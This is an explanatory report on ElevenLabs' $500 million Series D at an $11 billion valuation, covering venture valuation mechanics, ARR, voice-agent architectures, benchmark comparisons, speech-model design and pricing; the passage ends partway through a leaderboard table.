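# ElevenLabs' $500 million funding round at an $11 billion valuation, and the voice AI deals of January 2026

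## How start-ups are valued and how a computer holds a conversation

On 4 February 2026 ElevenLabs, a London-based company that makes synthetic speech, announced that it had raised $500 million at a valuation of $11 billion. ElevenLabs (2026) reported annual recurring revenue of more than $330 million at the end of 2025. The deal followed several large funding rounds in January for companies that sell voice agents or their components. Voice agents are systems that hold a spoken conversation and can act on it. Renbarger (2026), in *Investors Go Hard for Voice AI*, lists Decagon and Deepgram among these companies, and Parloa and LiveKit also raised money that month.

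### Rounds, shares and valuations

A start-up that needs cash before it makes a profit usually sells part of itself. In a funding round, it creates new shares and sells them, mostly to venture capital funds, at a negotiated price. A private company's rounds are lettered in order, so a Series D normally comes after Series A, B and C. Gornall and Strebulaev, in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, write that rounds are usually 12 to 24 months apart. Each round tends to create its own class of share, and the average company in their sample of 135 American start-ups with valuations above $1 billion had eight classes.

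The classes of shares differ mainly in what their owners get when a company does badly. Founders and employees typically hold common shares, while investors buy preferred shares. If the company closes or another firm buys it, preferred shareholders are usually entitled to their money back before common shareholders receive anything. They can also swap their preferred shares for common ones, and will do so when that pays better.

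Suppose a company has 90 million common shares, counting the options it has promised to staff, and sells 10 million new preferred shares at $10 each. It receives $100 million. The figure that reaches the headlines is the post-money valuation:

price of one new share × all shares, including the new ones = $10 × 100 million = $1 billion

Investors paid $100 million for a tenth of the invented company, and the $1 billion valuation applies their price per share to the other nine tenths. ElevenLabs' valuation is based on the sale of less than a twentieth of the company. If a buyer later takes over the invented company for $150 million, the investors collect their $100 million first, and the holders of the 90 million common shares divide the remaining $50 million, about 56 cents a share. At a sale price of $3 billion, the investors would instead convert their shares to common stock, and every share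 would fetch $30. The post-money formula treats all 100 million shares as if they carried the investors' protection, which is one reason a headline valuation can overstate what a company is worth.

Some share sales bring the company no money. In a tender offer, investors buy existing shares from employees or earlier backers in an organised sale. If staff at the invented company sell 5 million shares at $12 each, they receive $60 million, and the company's bank balance and its total of 100 million shares stay the same. Its reported valuation can still rise to $1.2 billion.

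### Annual recurring revenue

Young companies seldom have profits to judge, so investors look at revenue, usually annual recurring revenue, or ARR. The Information defines ARR as the subscription revenue a company expects over the next 12 months, based on what subscribers pay in the current month. Companies that charge by the minute or by the word project a year of usage revenue in the same way. Dividing the valuation by ARR gives the revenue multiple. If the invented company has ARR of $25 million, its $1 billion valuation is a multiple of 40, and most of that valuation depends on future sales.

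ARR gained its good reputation in an older software business, where customers paid per user, a year at a time, and rarely left. *Founders are using creative accounting to boost lofty 'ARR'* (Garfinkle, 2025) cites six venture capitalists who said AI founders were including trial projects, one-time deals and contracts that customers had not yet activated. One founder claimed $325,000 of ARR based on a two-week pilot and a belief that the customer would keep paying. Investors do not necessarily audit such figures before investing. Garfinkle names ElevenLabs and Decagon among the companies whose fast-rising ARR set the pace for others, but reports nothing irregular in either company's numbers. A year later, *AI startups face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth* (Chang, 2026) reported continuing doubts about whether companies clearly separate active business from contracts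 that have not yet produced sales.

Even an honest figure for annual recurring revenue (ARR) can mislead, because it treats a short period as typical. a16z speedrun's *Make ARR Useful Again*, a newsletter from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (an investor in ElevenLabs), points out that monthly revenue varies more at start-ups than at large companies. It adds that people also use "ARR" to mean "annual run rate", which can be based on revenue that need not recur.

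ChatGPT's advertising business is a recent example. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief said the business was running at $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days. Three billion dollars a year is $250 million a month. If the business earned that much in one month and kept to the earlier pace of about $167 million in the other eleven, it would bring in roughly $2.1 billion for the year, nearly a third less than the headline figure.

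When a company grows steadily, its ARR at the end of December is higher than its revenue for the year just ended and may well be lower than its revenue for the next year. ElevenLabs' $330 million is its annualized pace at the end of 2025, so its revenue for the whole year was presumably lower.

### One spoken question through a voice agent

Many voice agents use a chain of separate programs, which engineers call a cascade, to answer an airline customer who asks, "Can you move my flight to Friday?"

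The phone's microphone turns the sound into a stream of numbers, which the network carries to the agent in very short slices. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) fed three voice agents telephone-quality audio in slices that each held 20 milliseconds of sound, or 160 numbers. Speech recognition software turns the slices into text while the caller is still talking. A separate detector checks whether the caller has finished the request.

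Once the detector signals that the caller has finished speaking, the text and the airline's instructions go to a language model, the kind of program behind a written chatbot. To change a booking, the model first issues a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out in the airline's reservation system. The result comes back as text, and the model uses it to write a reply. Text-to-speech software starts turning the reply into audio before the model has finished writing it, and the audio is sent over the network to the caller.

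Turn-taking means deciding when the other speaker has finished and when to start or stop talking. This is hard because a caller may pause halfway through a booking number without having finished, or murmur "uh-huh" without wanting the agent to stop.

Latency is the delay between the end of the caller's speech and the start of the reply, and nearly every stage of the chain can add to it. Popoca Moran and colleagues cite research across ten languages in which the most common gap between human speakers was at most a fifth of a second. The agents in their own test typically took between 2.4 and 3.1 seconds to reply.

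### One model in place of the chain

The alternative is a direct speech model, a single neural network that takes in audio and produces audio. Uberti and Malkani (2026), both engineers at OpenAI, argue for this approach in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*. A transcript loses tone and pacing, which a direct model can use, and running the stages in series adds delay. OpenAI's earlier direct models still had to wait for a turn detector before replying. GPT-Live, which the company launched in July 2026, does not need the detector because it is full-duplex, meaning it processes the caller's speech while producing its own.

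Independent tests support part of this. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the software company ServiceNow, tested 12 voice systems on 213 simulated service calls. The three direct models, all older than GPT-Live, scored 0.82 or 0.83 for turn-taking, where 1 is perfect, while the seven chained systems scored between 0.28 and 0.58. When the simulated callers spoke with a French accent, the chained systems' task completion rate fell by an average of 10 percentage points, while the direct models showed no significant loss of accuracy.

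The direct models had no such lead in completing tasks correctly on a clear line with no accent. A chain using Deepgram's speech recognition and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met the benchmark's accuracy standard in 50 percent of attempts, ElevenLabs' own agent platform in 49 percent, and the best direct model, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5, in 47 percent. The more accurate chains were slower, with average delays above five seconds when they made a tool call. Direct models also broke the client's policies in more conversations, by about 25 percentage points. Bogavelli and colleagues treat this figure with caution because a system that never reaches the end of a call has fewer chances to break a rule.

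Popoca Moran and colleagues, mostly from a freight technology company, came closer to a like-for-like comparison. They played three agents the same recorded lines of a Mexican haulier haggling over the price of a trip. Two agents were chains that combined Deepgram's speech recognition, a small OpenAI language model and ElevenLabs' speech. One chain ran on LiveKit's software and the other on Pipecat, a rival framework. The third agent was GPT-Live. Over 77 calls with each agent, the typical delay was 2.4 seconds for GPT-Live and 2.6 for the Pipecat chain, a difference that was not statistically significant. The LiveKit chain took 3.1 seconds, largely because its audio travelled over the internet to a server and back, while Pipecat ran on the test computer.

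The agents differed more in how well they understood the caller. Both chains mistranscribed about 13 percent of the sums of money, compared with just under 3 percent for GPT-Live. At one point the haulier corrects an asking price from 18,000 pesos to 18,500. The recogniser usually dropped the "five hundred", and the language model carried on with 18,000. An early error can pass through the whole chain like this because the later stages never receive the original sound. The chains also sometimes treated a murmur of agreement as an answer. In a separate set of 15 calls per agent, an "ok" spoken over the agent's voice led the Pipecat chain to register a deal three times and the LiveKit chain twice, while GPT-Live never did.

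A different problem with GPT-Live is that it can speak while a tool call is still running, and so can promise things the tool has not approved. In 61 of its 77 calls it offered the haulier some non-monetary benefit that the approval software had no record of, compared with 16 calls for one chain and 20 for the other. Once it offered 24,000 pesos when the ceiling was 21,000. All the recordings came from one speaker, the chains ran on default settings, and GPT-Live used a different model for the conversation. The test is therefore better evidence of the kinds of mistake each design makes than of how often a business would see them.

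A chain's main advantage is control. Text passes between its stages, so a company can inspect or edit what the agent is about to say. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) says this makes chains more reliable. The company can also replace one supplier without rebuilding the rest, or run the system on its own machines. The tutorial *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) reports that a chain started speaking after about 0.76 seconds. A direct model took about 0.70 seconds through its provider's cloud service, but the only direct model that the tutorial's builders could host entirely themselves took about 146 seconds.

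The two designs have also begun to merge. GPT-Live passes harder questions to a text model, which deals with a limitation that OpenAI's executives acknowledge, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026). Developers can choose that text model, including one from another company, and pay OpenAI 5 cents a minute for the voice layer, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). The merged design therefore keeps the language model in the middle of the chain but drops the separate recognition and speech stages, from which Deepgram and ElevenLabs earn money.

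### The five companies in the chain

Three of the five companies can work on the same call, as they did in the freight test. LiveKit supplies the live audio connection between caller and agent, and software that coordinates the stages. Deepgram is best known for recognition, which turns sound into text, and ElevenLabs made its name with the final step, turning text into sound.

Parloa and Decagon sell complete automated customer service agents to companies that would rather not choose a speech recogniser or a voice themselves. ElevenLabs now competes with them through its ElevenAgents platform, which handles work such as customer support and inbound sales for clients including Deutsche Telekom and Revolut. It also still sells speech technology to developers who build their own agents.

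## The terms and timeline of the ElevenLabs round

Piotr Dąbkowski and Mati Staniszewski, who both grew up in Poland, founded ElevenLabs in 2022. Dąbkowski had worked on machine learning at Google. Staniszewski had worked at Palantir, an American data analysis company, where he helped businesses and governments use its software. They wanted a better way to dub films and television. When ElevenLabs (2023) announced its first funding in January of that year, it promised to use the money to develop dubbing software.

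### Six prices in under four years

By February 2026, investors had bought ElevenLabs shares at six successive valuations, five in funding rounds and one in a September 2025 tender offer.

| Announced | Event | Amount | Valuation | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | First round ("pre-seed") | $2 million | $9 million | Credo Ventures |
| June 2023 | Series A | $19 million | about $100 million | Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Andreessen Horowitz |
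| January 2024 | Series B | $80 million | $1.1 billion | Andreessen Horowitz |
| January 2025 | Series C | $180 million | $3.3 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, ICONIQ |
| September 2025 | Tender offer | $100 million | $6.6 billion | Sequoia Capital, ICONIQ |
| February 2026 | Series D | $500 million | $11 billion | Sequoia Capital |

The five rounds add up to the total that ElevenLabs gave in February 2026:

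$2 million + $19 million + $80 million + $180 million + $500 million = $781 million

The sum excludes the tender's $100 million because that money went to employees. A year earlier, Wilson Sonsini, the company's law firm, had put the total for the first four rounds at $281 million, which is consistent with the sum. *ElevenLabs IPO*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, gives a total of $780.55 million. This is slightly lower because the share classes Forge lists for the first round add up to about $1.55 million instead of $2 million.

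The early valuations are less certain than the amounts. ElevenLabs (2026) gave the $9 million figure in September 2026, when it announced a later tender at $22 billion. For the Series A, Confino (2024), in *Another AI unicorn?*, cites a $100 million valuation from PitchBook, a database of private deals, while Forge estimates $120 million. Both may be right, because PitchBook may have recorded the valuation before the $19 million investment and Forge the valuation after it, which would be $119 million. Confino attributes the Series B's $1.1 billion valuation to an unnamed person, but Forge's estimate of $1.09 billion supports it.

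Forge also lists the share price in each round, which is a better guide to an early investor's gain than the valuation. A share cost about 8 cents in the first round. Between the Series C and the Series D, the share price rose 3.1 times, from $17.47 to $54.18. ElevenLabs' valuation rose 3.3 times over the same period because the number of shares also grew.

Existing shareholders bought the stock in the September tender and set its price. ElevenLabs' *Announcing an Employee Tender Offer at $6.6B valuation* lists them as Sequoia, ICONIQ, Andreessen Horowitz, Smash Capital and World Innovation Lab.

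### The February announcement

The press learned of the tender about a week before the company confirmed it, according to Tech.eu's *ElevenLabs confirms employee share sale at $6.6BN valuation* (2025). News of the Series D also came out early. On 18 January 2026 the Financial Times reported that ElevenLabs was in talks to raise hundreds of millions of dollars at an $11 billion valuation, a story relayed in PYMNTS's *Voice AI Startup ElevenLabs Eyes $11 Billion Valuation*. BusinessCloud, citing the same report, added that this valuation would make ElevenLabs Britain's most valuable AI start-up. The company announced the round 17 days later at the reported valuation, so it and its investors had probably more or less agreed on a price by mid-January.

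Sequoia Capital, an American venture capital firm, led the round, and its partner Andrew Reed joined the ElevenLabs board. A lead investor normally negotiates the price, which the others then accept or decline. Sequoia had already invested in the Series B and co-led the tender, so a higher price would increase the paper value of its existing stake but also make its new shares more expensive. Lightspeed Venture Partners, Evantic Capital and BOND had no earlier stake, so their decision to invest at this price is somewhat better evidence of the company's market value.

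ElevenLabs said that Andreessen Horowitz "quadrupled down" and ICONIQ "tripled down", but it is not clear whether those words refer to dollars or to the number of investments. The company also described both purchases as "super pro-rata", meaning that each firm bought more than it needed to keep its percentage of the company steady as new shares were issued. Both firms therefore came out of the round with a larger share of ElevenLabs. Five other existing investors also took part, and the company expected to name more investors later in February.

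Much of the spending plan concerned ElevenAgents, which ElevenLabs wants businesses to use for marketing and internal work as well as customer service and sales. The company also planned research on conversational speech models that convey emotion, on dubbing, and on "audio general intelligence", a phrase it did not define. It meant to build up local sales teams in 14 cities, including London, Warsaw, Tokyo and São Paulo. Staniszewski also spoke of combining its audio with video for people who make films and advertisements. ElevenLabs did not include a budget for these plans in the announcement, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $500 million would go to research and how much to sales.

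Staniszewski also said the company was building "toward IPO and beyond" but gave no date. An initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public, would require ElevenLabs to publish audited accounts. According to Forge's page, updated in late October 2026, ElevenLabs had not yet filed for one.

### A round that stayed open

ElevenLabs' February announcement covered only the first close of its Series D. A close is a completed sale of shares to one group of investors. A company can announce the first close and keep selling shares on the same terms for months.

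On 12 March, Robinhood Ventures Fund I, a fund run by the American share-trading company Robinhood, bought Series D preferred shares in ElevenLabs for $19,999,971. Robinhood (2026) described the purchase as a primary transaction, meaning the fund bought new shares and its money went to ElevenLabs. The fund's annual report (Robinhood, 2026) lists 369,156 Series D-1 shares, which works out at $54.18 each, the same price that Forge gives for the February sale.

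US rules generally reserve private companies' shares for institutions and wealthy individuals. Robinhood's fund gets around this by listing its own shares on the New York Stock Exchange, where anyone with a brokerage account can buy them. ElevenLabs later presented the arrangement as a chance for the creators who use its software to own a stake in the company. The fund gives them only a small, indirect stake. On 31 March, ElevenLabs shares made up about 3 percent of the fund's $655 million in net assets, and more than half of the fund was still in money market funds, which are close to cash.

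People who buy into the fund also know less than a venture investor would. Schwartz (2026) pointed out that they do not see the private companies' finances, and that the prospectus warns that the holdings' value is uncertain. Because ElevenLabs shares have no public market, the fund's manager has to estimate their value. According to Robinhood's *Q2 ‘26 Market Insights* (2026), the fund still valued the stake on 30 June at about $20 million, the price it had paid.

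On 5 May, ElevenLabs announced what it called the third close. ElevenLabs (2026) named the asset managers BlackRock, Wellington, D.E. Shaw and Schroders among the new shareholders. Several customers also invested, including Nvidia, the Spanish bank Santander and Deutsche Telekom. More than 30 actors, musicians, athletes and entertainment executives invested for the first time, including Jamie Foxx, Eva Longoria and Hwang Dong-hyuk, who created the television series *Squid Game*.

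SiliconANGLE's *ElevenLabs adds high-profile investors after annualized revenue tops $500M* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose the size of the extension. The company said the whole round had passed $550 million, according to Tech.eu's *ElevenLabs adds BlackRock, Nvidia and Jamie Foxx to $550M+ Series D* (2026). If the total was not far above that, the investors who joined after February together put in little more than $50 million, including $20 million from Robinhood's fund. The well-known investors announced in May may have helped ElevenLabs more through publicity than through the money they put in.

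Some outlets mistakenly reported the May close as a new $500 million, an understandable error because the February figure was also $500 million and the May announcement put annual recurring revenue above that amount. ElevenLabs also completed a second $100 million tender offer for its staff, then 530 people. The tender is separate from the Series D, and the announcement did not include its price.

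In June, after the third close, Vinci, an investment company belonging to Poland's state development bank BGK, put $11 million into what its lawyers, Greenberg Traurig (2026), called the extended Series D, still at a valuation of $11 billion. BGK did not disclose the size of its stake (Notes from Poland, 2026), but $11 million at that valuation buys about 0.1% of the company. The bank's main aim was to support AI Lab Poland, a planned national centre for researchers, investors and developers. XYZ's *ElevenLabs deal signals push to build Poland’s AI ecosystem* likewise suggests that the centre may matter more than the modest sum.

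The later purchases are weak evidence of whether $11 billion was the right price in February. Robinhood's fund paid the February share price in March, and Vinci invested at the February valuation in June, when ElevenLabs was reporting much higher revenue. A buyer could have thought $11 billion too high in February but reasonable by the summer.

### Customers as shareholders

ElevenLabs wrote in May that many of the largest companies building with its technology "are now investing in us too". Some of them had invested before. Forge lists the investment arms of Deutsche Telekom, the Dutch telecoms company KPN and the software company Salesforce among the investors in the Series C of January 2025, and it also lists Salesforce's arm in the Series B a year earlier. Nvidia and Santander appear only in the Series D.

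Deutsche Telekom uses ElevenLabs' technology for customer support agents, marketing videos and an assistant that people can summon during a phone call to translate. As a customer, it knows about the product's faults and delays, and perhaps about rival suppliers' offers, which a venture fund would have to ask about. Its decision to invest a second time is therefore a mild point in ElevenLabs' favour. It also suggests that Deutsche Telekom expects to remain a customer, since the loss of such a large client would hurt the value of its own shares in ElevenLabs.

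Deutsche Telekom invested through a separate unit, T.Capital, and Nvidia through its fund, NVentures. Units like these often invest to learn about a technology or to earn a return, so their interest does not prove that the people running the call centres are satisfied. A small stake costs a large corporation very little, and ElevenLabs has not said how much any of these customers invested. As shareholders, they also benefit when ElevenLabs looks successful, which is a reason to treat their praise with caution. Karine Peters, a managing director at T.Capital, called ElevenLabs "a category leader" in the May announcement.

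Another concern is circular revenue. If a customer invests in a supplier and some of that money returns to the supplier as sales, the same money counts toward both the funding total and the revenue used to justify the valuation. There is no sign that this happened at ElevenLabs, but its funding announcements do not show how much of its revenue comes from shareholders, so outsiders cannot measure the overlap.

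### What is public about the terms

The company's announcements cover the amount, the valuation and the investors. Its certificate of incorporation sets out the rights attached to each class of share, and Forge publishes a summary.

According to Forge, Series D shareholders have a "1x non-participating" preference, meaning that in a sale they can either take back what they paid or convert to common shares. All classes of preferred shares rank equally. The shares also carry an 8 percent non-cumulative dividend, so ElevenLabs owes nothing for a year in which it doesn't pay one. These terms are ordinary; harsher ones give investors a multiple of their money, or let them take their money back and also share in the remainder.

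Even ordinary terms give strong protection at this price. Investors had put roughly $830 million into preferred shares by May. If ElevenLabs had no large debts and a buyer paid $1 billion for it, less than a tenth of its valuation, the Series D investors would still get all their money back. Employees with common shares would have far less to divide. Preferred shares usually convert to common shares in an IPO, which ends this protection.

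Investors in the Series D spent about $467 million of the first $500 million on D-1 shares at $54.18 each. The other $33 million or so bought three smaller classes, D-2 to D-4, at $42.14 to $48.76 a share, discounts of between 10 and 22 percent. Cheaper classes often appear when investors have advanced money before a round in return for a discount. Forge does not give the reason in this case, but if investors did that here, some of the $500 million had reached ElevenLabs before February.

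Only Robinhood's and Vinci's investments in the round have published amounts. The announcements and Forge's summary do not include the founders' remaining stakes, the total number of shares, or any vetoes investors hold over company decisions.

ElevenLabs' announcement does not say whether the $11 billion valuation is post-money or pre-money, which leaves out the new investment. Neither do Wilson Sonsini, Reuters' *ElevenLabs secures $11 billion valuation in latest funding round* (2026) or Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup ElevenLabs More Than Triples Valuation to $11 Billion* (2026). Forge labels the figure post-money, but a note on the page says its post-money valuations are estimates based on certificates of incorporation. Robinhood's annual report supports the share price of $54.18 but does not give the total number of shares, which outsiders would need to check the valuation. At that price,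 a post-money valuation of $11 billion would require about 203 million shares, including staff options.

The $11 billion valuation is probably post-money, since start-ups usually announce that figure. If it is pre-money, the post-money valuation would be $11.5 billion, and the first $500 million would have bought 4.3 percent of the company instead of 4.5 percent.

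## How ElevenLabs' speech models work and what it sells

ElevenLabs publishes little about the design of its speech models. *Models*, part of its documentation, covers languages, delays and length limits, but not how the software works. In *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*, the company's founders, Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026), advertise "a new architecture built for performance". Academic and open-source teams describe their systems far more fully. Most of those systems prepare the text, predict a compressed version of the speech and then turn that into sound. ElevenLabs' models probably do something similar, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

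### From text to sound

Writing leaves out much of what a person needs to read it aloud. The height 6'2" has to become "six foot two" and Chapter XVII "chapter seventeen", while an email address has to keep every character. Spelling does not always determine pronunciation either, since "wound" sounds different in "the nurse dressed the wound" and "the nurse wound the bandage". Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests for all these problems, according to its *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. Reeve, in *Eleven v3 is Now Generally Available*, gives the example of a German phone number, +49 170 9876543. A person would normally read out the digits, but software can treat 170 as a quantity and produce "one hundred and seventy". Many systems also convert the text into phonemes, symbols for individual speech sounds.

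The next step is to predict the sound. A digital recording is a list of numbers, about 24,000 a second for good-quality speech, and predicting them one at a time would be slow. Most systems instead predict a more compact description. This may be a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time, or a sequence of audio tokens, which are entries in a learned catalogue of sound patterns.

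Meta's EnCodec, an open audio compressor from 2022, produces tokens of this kind. One neural network compresses a recording into 75 frames a second. In a common setting, it represents each frame with eight tokens, each chosen from a list of 1,024. The first token gives a rough approximation of the sound, and each later one corrects some of the remaining error. That makes 75 × 8 = 600 tokens a second instead of 24,000 numbers. Another network, the decoder, turns the tokens back into sound.

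VALL-E, which Microsoft researchers described in 2023, predicts EnCodec's tokens in much the same way as a chatbot's language model predicts words. Its inputs are the phonemes of the text and a three-second recording of a voice. It predicts the first token of each frame in order, and each prediction depends on everything before it:

probability of the speech = product, over every frame *t*, of P(token *t* | text, voice sample, tokens before *t*)

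This network runs 750 times for ten seconds of speech. A companion network fills in the other seven tokens of each frame, and the decoder produces the audio. At each step the program picks at random among the more likely tokens, so the same sentence can sound slightly different each time.

Other systems work on the whole passage at once. F5-TTS, an open system from 2024, starts with random noise and repeatedly refines it into a spectrogram that fits the text and the voice sample. A decoder called a vocoder then turns the spectrogram into sound.

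Intonation comes from the same prediction. In the recordings used for training, many questions end on a rising pitch, and a line that follows "she whispered" tends to be quiet. The surrounding text therefore changes which sounds are probable. Staniszewski and Dabkowski give the example "I need you to stay calm", which a doctor might say gently to a frightened patient and a game character might shout before a battle. A model that receives only that sentence cannot distinguish the two scenes. Users can also type directions into the text, such as "[whispers]", which ElevenLabs calls audio tags.

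### How a short sample becomes a voice clone

VALL-E's developers trained it on about 60,000 hours of English speech from thousands of people, not to imitate anyone in particular. In such recordings a voice usually stays the same from one second to the next, so the most probable continuation of a three-second sample is more speech in the same voice. The program puts the sample before the new speech, as if the person had just finished one sentence and was starting another. The network does not change, so imitating a new voice requires only a new sample.

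This method copies more than the voice, and VALL-E also tended to keep the sample's mood and the acoustics of the room. A few calm seconds reveal little about how someone shouts or laughs, so the model must rely on patterns it learned from other people. A longer sample can help. When Artificial Analysis clones voices for its tests, it gives each model the full reference recording if the model accepts it, and otherwise usually a clip of 5 to 15 seconds.

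ElevenLabs sells two kinds of voice clone. An Instant Voice Clone needs only a short sample, which makes it easy to misuse, and presumably works roughly as described above. A Professional Voice Clone involves fine-tuning, which changes the model itself by training it further on recordings of one speaker. In November 2026 ElevenLabs made fine-tuning on its newest model, Eleven v4, available to all customers.

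### From Eleven v1 to Eleven v4

ElevenLabs announced its first model, Eleven v1, together with its first funding round in January 2023. Multilingual v2 followed that August. It now generates speech in 29 languages, and ElevenLabs still markets it as its most stable model for long recordings.

The next few releases mainly improved speed. ElevenLabs' *Turbo v2 is Here!* reports a delay of about 400 milliseconds for Turbo v2, less than half that of the v1 models. Turbo v2.5, released in July 2024, cut the delay for English by another quarter and extended the fast model to 32 languages, according to ElevenLabs' *Introducing Turbo v2.5*. Flash v2.5 followed in December 2024 and was faster still.

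ElevenLabs designed Eleven v3 primarily for expressiveness. It released a test version in June 2025, with audio tags and dialogue between several speakers, and made the model generally available in February 2026. Reeve reports that users preferred the finished version to the test version 72 percent of the time. With the Series D announcement, ElevenLabs introduced v3 Conversational, a faster variant for voice agents.

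ElevenLabs released Eleven v4 and v4 Turbo on 28 September 2026, two days before it announced the tender offer at a $22 billion valuation. They support more than 90 languages, compared with more than 70 for v3. In late November, ElevenLabs raised the limit on a single request from 10,000 characters to 100,000, or about 100 minutes of audio, according to its *Swift SDK v4*. Audiobook producers therefore have fewer separate pieces to join.

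Since February 2025 ElevenLabs has also sold speech recognition, called Scribe. A real-time version followed in November 2025, with a delay of under 150 milliseconds according to AdTech Today's *ElevenLabs launches Scribe v2 Realtime* (2025). ElevenLabs measured 27 percent fewer word errors for Scribe v3, released in November 2026, than for its predecessor on FLEURS, a public test set in 102 languages. FLEURS consists of sentences that people read aloud, so the improvement on a noisy phone call could be larger or smaller. The live version also predicts when a speaker has finished a turn, whereas the older one could mistake the first pause for the end.

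The newest product line, Eleven Realtime, is a complete voice agent. ElevenLabs began releasing it on 19 October 2026 and opened it to all customers in November. The company lists it as "Speech to Speech" in its price list, but describes it in the documentation as "speech recognition, turn-taking, LLM, and voice, tuned as one system". That sounds more like a chain of matched parts than a direct speech model.

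### Expressiveness and speed

A larger network can learn finer details of delivery, but each prediction takes longer. At 75 frames a second, the model has about 13 milliseconds to produce each frame if the audio is to play without gaps. This limit matters for phone calls, where the caller is waiting for a reply, but not for audiobooks, which can be generated in advance.

The speech model also has less context in live conversation, because a voice agent starts talking before its language model has finished the reply. The agent may start playing a sentence before it has the words that would show whether the sentence is an apology or a joke. Waiting for the whole sentence would improve the intonation but lengthen the pause before the agent speaks.

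ElevenLabs sells separate models for the two jobs. It gives a typical delay, excluding network time, of about 100 milliseconds for v4 Turbo and Flash v2.5, and 165 for v3 Conversational. Its price list, *Flexible pricing for your needs*, gives 75 milliseconds for Flash and 280 for v3 Conversational, so buyers would do well to run their own measurements. The differences are small in a complete agent. Saving 65 milliseconds would have cut the typical reply time in the freight company's test by less than 3 percent.

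Inworld, a competitor, argues that a good production model needs no separate "speed" version, and says that its TTS-1.5 Max responds within about 200 milliseconds for 90 percent of requests. Inworld has an interest in the comparison, but listeners rated that model above Eleven v3 in spring 2026. So the trade-off between speed and quality depends on how well a model is designed as well as on its size. ElevenLabs now promises v4's expressiveness at Turbo speed, for half of v4's price.

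### Three products and who buys them

In February 2026 ElevenLabs divided its business into three products. ElevenAPI gives software developers direct access to the models so they can build speech into their own products. Meta, Epic Games, Salesforce and the legal AI company Harvey use it. ElevenLabs says its customers' platforms reach more than a billion people, but that figure counts every user of those platforms, whether or not they hear an ElevenLabs voice.

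ElevenCreative is a set of editing tools for people who make audio and video. Duolingo, Nvidia and *TIME* use it to produce material and adapt it for other countries. ElevenLabs now advertises it for music, sound effects, images and video as well as speech.

ElevenAgents is ElevenLabs' platform for voice and chat agents. Its customers in February included the payments company Square and the Ukrainian government, and Stripe, the insurer Admiral and the Greek government have since joined. ElevenLabs reported in September that the agents were handling more than 15 million conversations a week, three times as many as in February. Staniszewski expects such agents to become "as essential as cloud or payments" within a few years (quoted in Murphy, 2026, *Building the interaction layer for AI*).

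ElevenLabs can use other companies' models for parts of an agent. In late November it added OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models and Google's Gemini 4 models to the language models that customers can choose from. OpenAI and Google also sell their own voice models, so ElevenLabs depends on two of its competitors for part of what it sells.

### What a book and a phone call cost

ElevenLabs charges for speech by the character. In its November 2026 price list, 1,000 characters cost 8 cents with v4 and 4 cents with v4 Turbo. In June the equivalent prices were 10 cents and 5 cents, according to Puter's *ElevenLabs API Pricing* (2026), so the company has cut them by a fifth.

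ElevenLabs treats 1,000 characters as about a minute of speech. On that basis a ten-hour audiobook costs:

600 minutes × $0.08 = $48 with v4, or $24 with v4 Turbo

This is probably a little high. Artificial Analysis assumes a reading speed of 150 words, or 825 characters, a minute, so ten hours is 495,000 characters, which cost about $40 with v4. The DAISY Consortium's *AI Text To Speech Cost Comparison* uses a typical novel of 90,000 words, which would also last ten hours at that speed, but counts only 423,000 characters, which would cost $34. That is only 4.7 characters a word, so the count may leave out spaces. Retakes and a human editor's time can add to any of these costs.

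Converting speech into text is much cheaper. Scribe v3 costs 20 cents an hour, so a transcript of the same ten-hour book would cost $2. Dubbing is at the high end. The newer model costs $2.20 a minute, or $132 for an hour of video.

Eleven Realtime costs 8 cents a minute for phone calls, plus the language model's usage, so a five-minute call costs 40 cents before the model charge. The subscription plans suggest what the total would be. The Business plan costs $990 a month and includes an estimated 11,794 minutes with Realtime's Mini version or 9,714 with Max, which is meant for more complex tasks. At 8.4 cents a minute with Mini and 10.2 cents with Max, the full cost of the call is about 42 cents or 51 cents. The same call would cost 25 cents with GPT-Live's voice layer, plus the text model.

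The subscription price works out at 8 cents per 1,000 characters of v4 on every plan from the $6 Starter to the $990 Business. Larger plans allow more simultaneous calls, with a limit of 4 Realtime calls for pay-as-you-go customers and 40 for Business customers. Calls above the limit cost 16 cents a minute. A large call centre would need a negotiated contract. Enterprise customers brought in 55 percent of ElevenLabs' revenue by September 2026, and many of them presumably don't pay list prices.

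### Blind listening tests

No formula measures how natural a voice sounds, so researchers ask people to judge. In Artificial Analysis's tests, a listener hears two clips of the same text from different, unnamed models and must choose one, with no option for a tie. The company evens out the volume, shuffles the order and requires listeners to play a minimum portion of each clip. Most published ratings come from a paid panel, and for English the panel members are native speakers living in the United States or Britain.

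A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model then finds the set of ratings that best explains all the votes. The ratings use the Elo scale, familiar from chess, on which only the difference between two scores matters:

expected share of votes for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Equal ratings mean an even split. A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64 percent of the votes.

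The standings below come from Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* in the summer of 2026, before v4 came out. The leaderboard then covered 92 models. "Open weights" means anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The vote shares are calculated from the formula, and the book costs assume a book of 495,000 characters at the prices listed at the time.

| Model | Released | Rating | Expected share of votes against Eleven v3 | Price per million characters | Ten-hour book |
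|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simba 3.2 (Speechify) | July 2026 | 1,229 | 58% | $10 | $5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS (Google) | April 2026 | 1,212 | 56% | $18.30 | $9 |
| Eleven v3 (ElevenLabs) | February 2026 | 1,173 | – | $100 | $50 |
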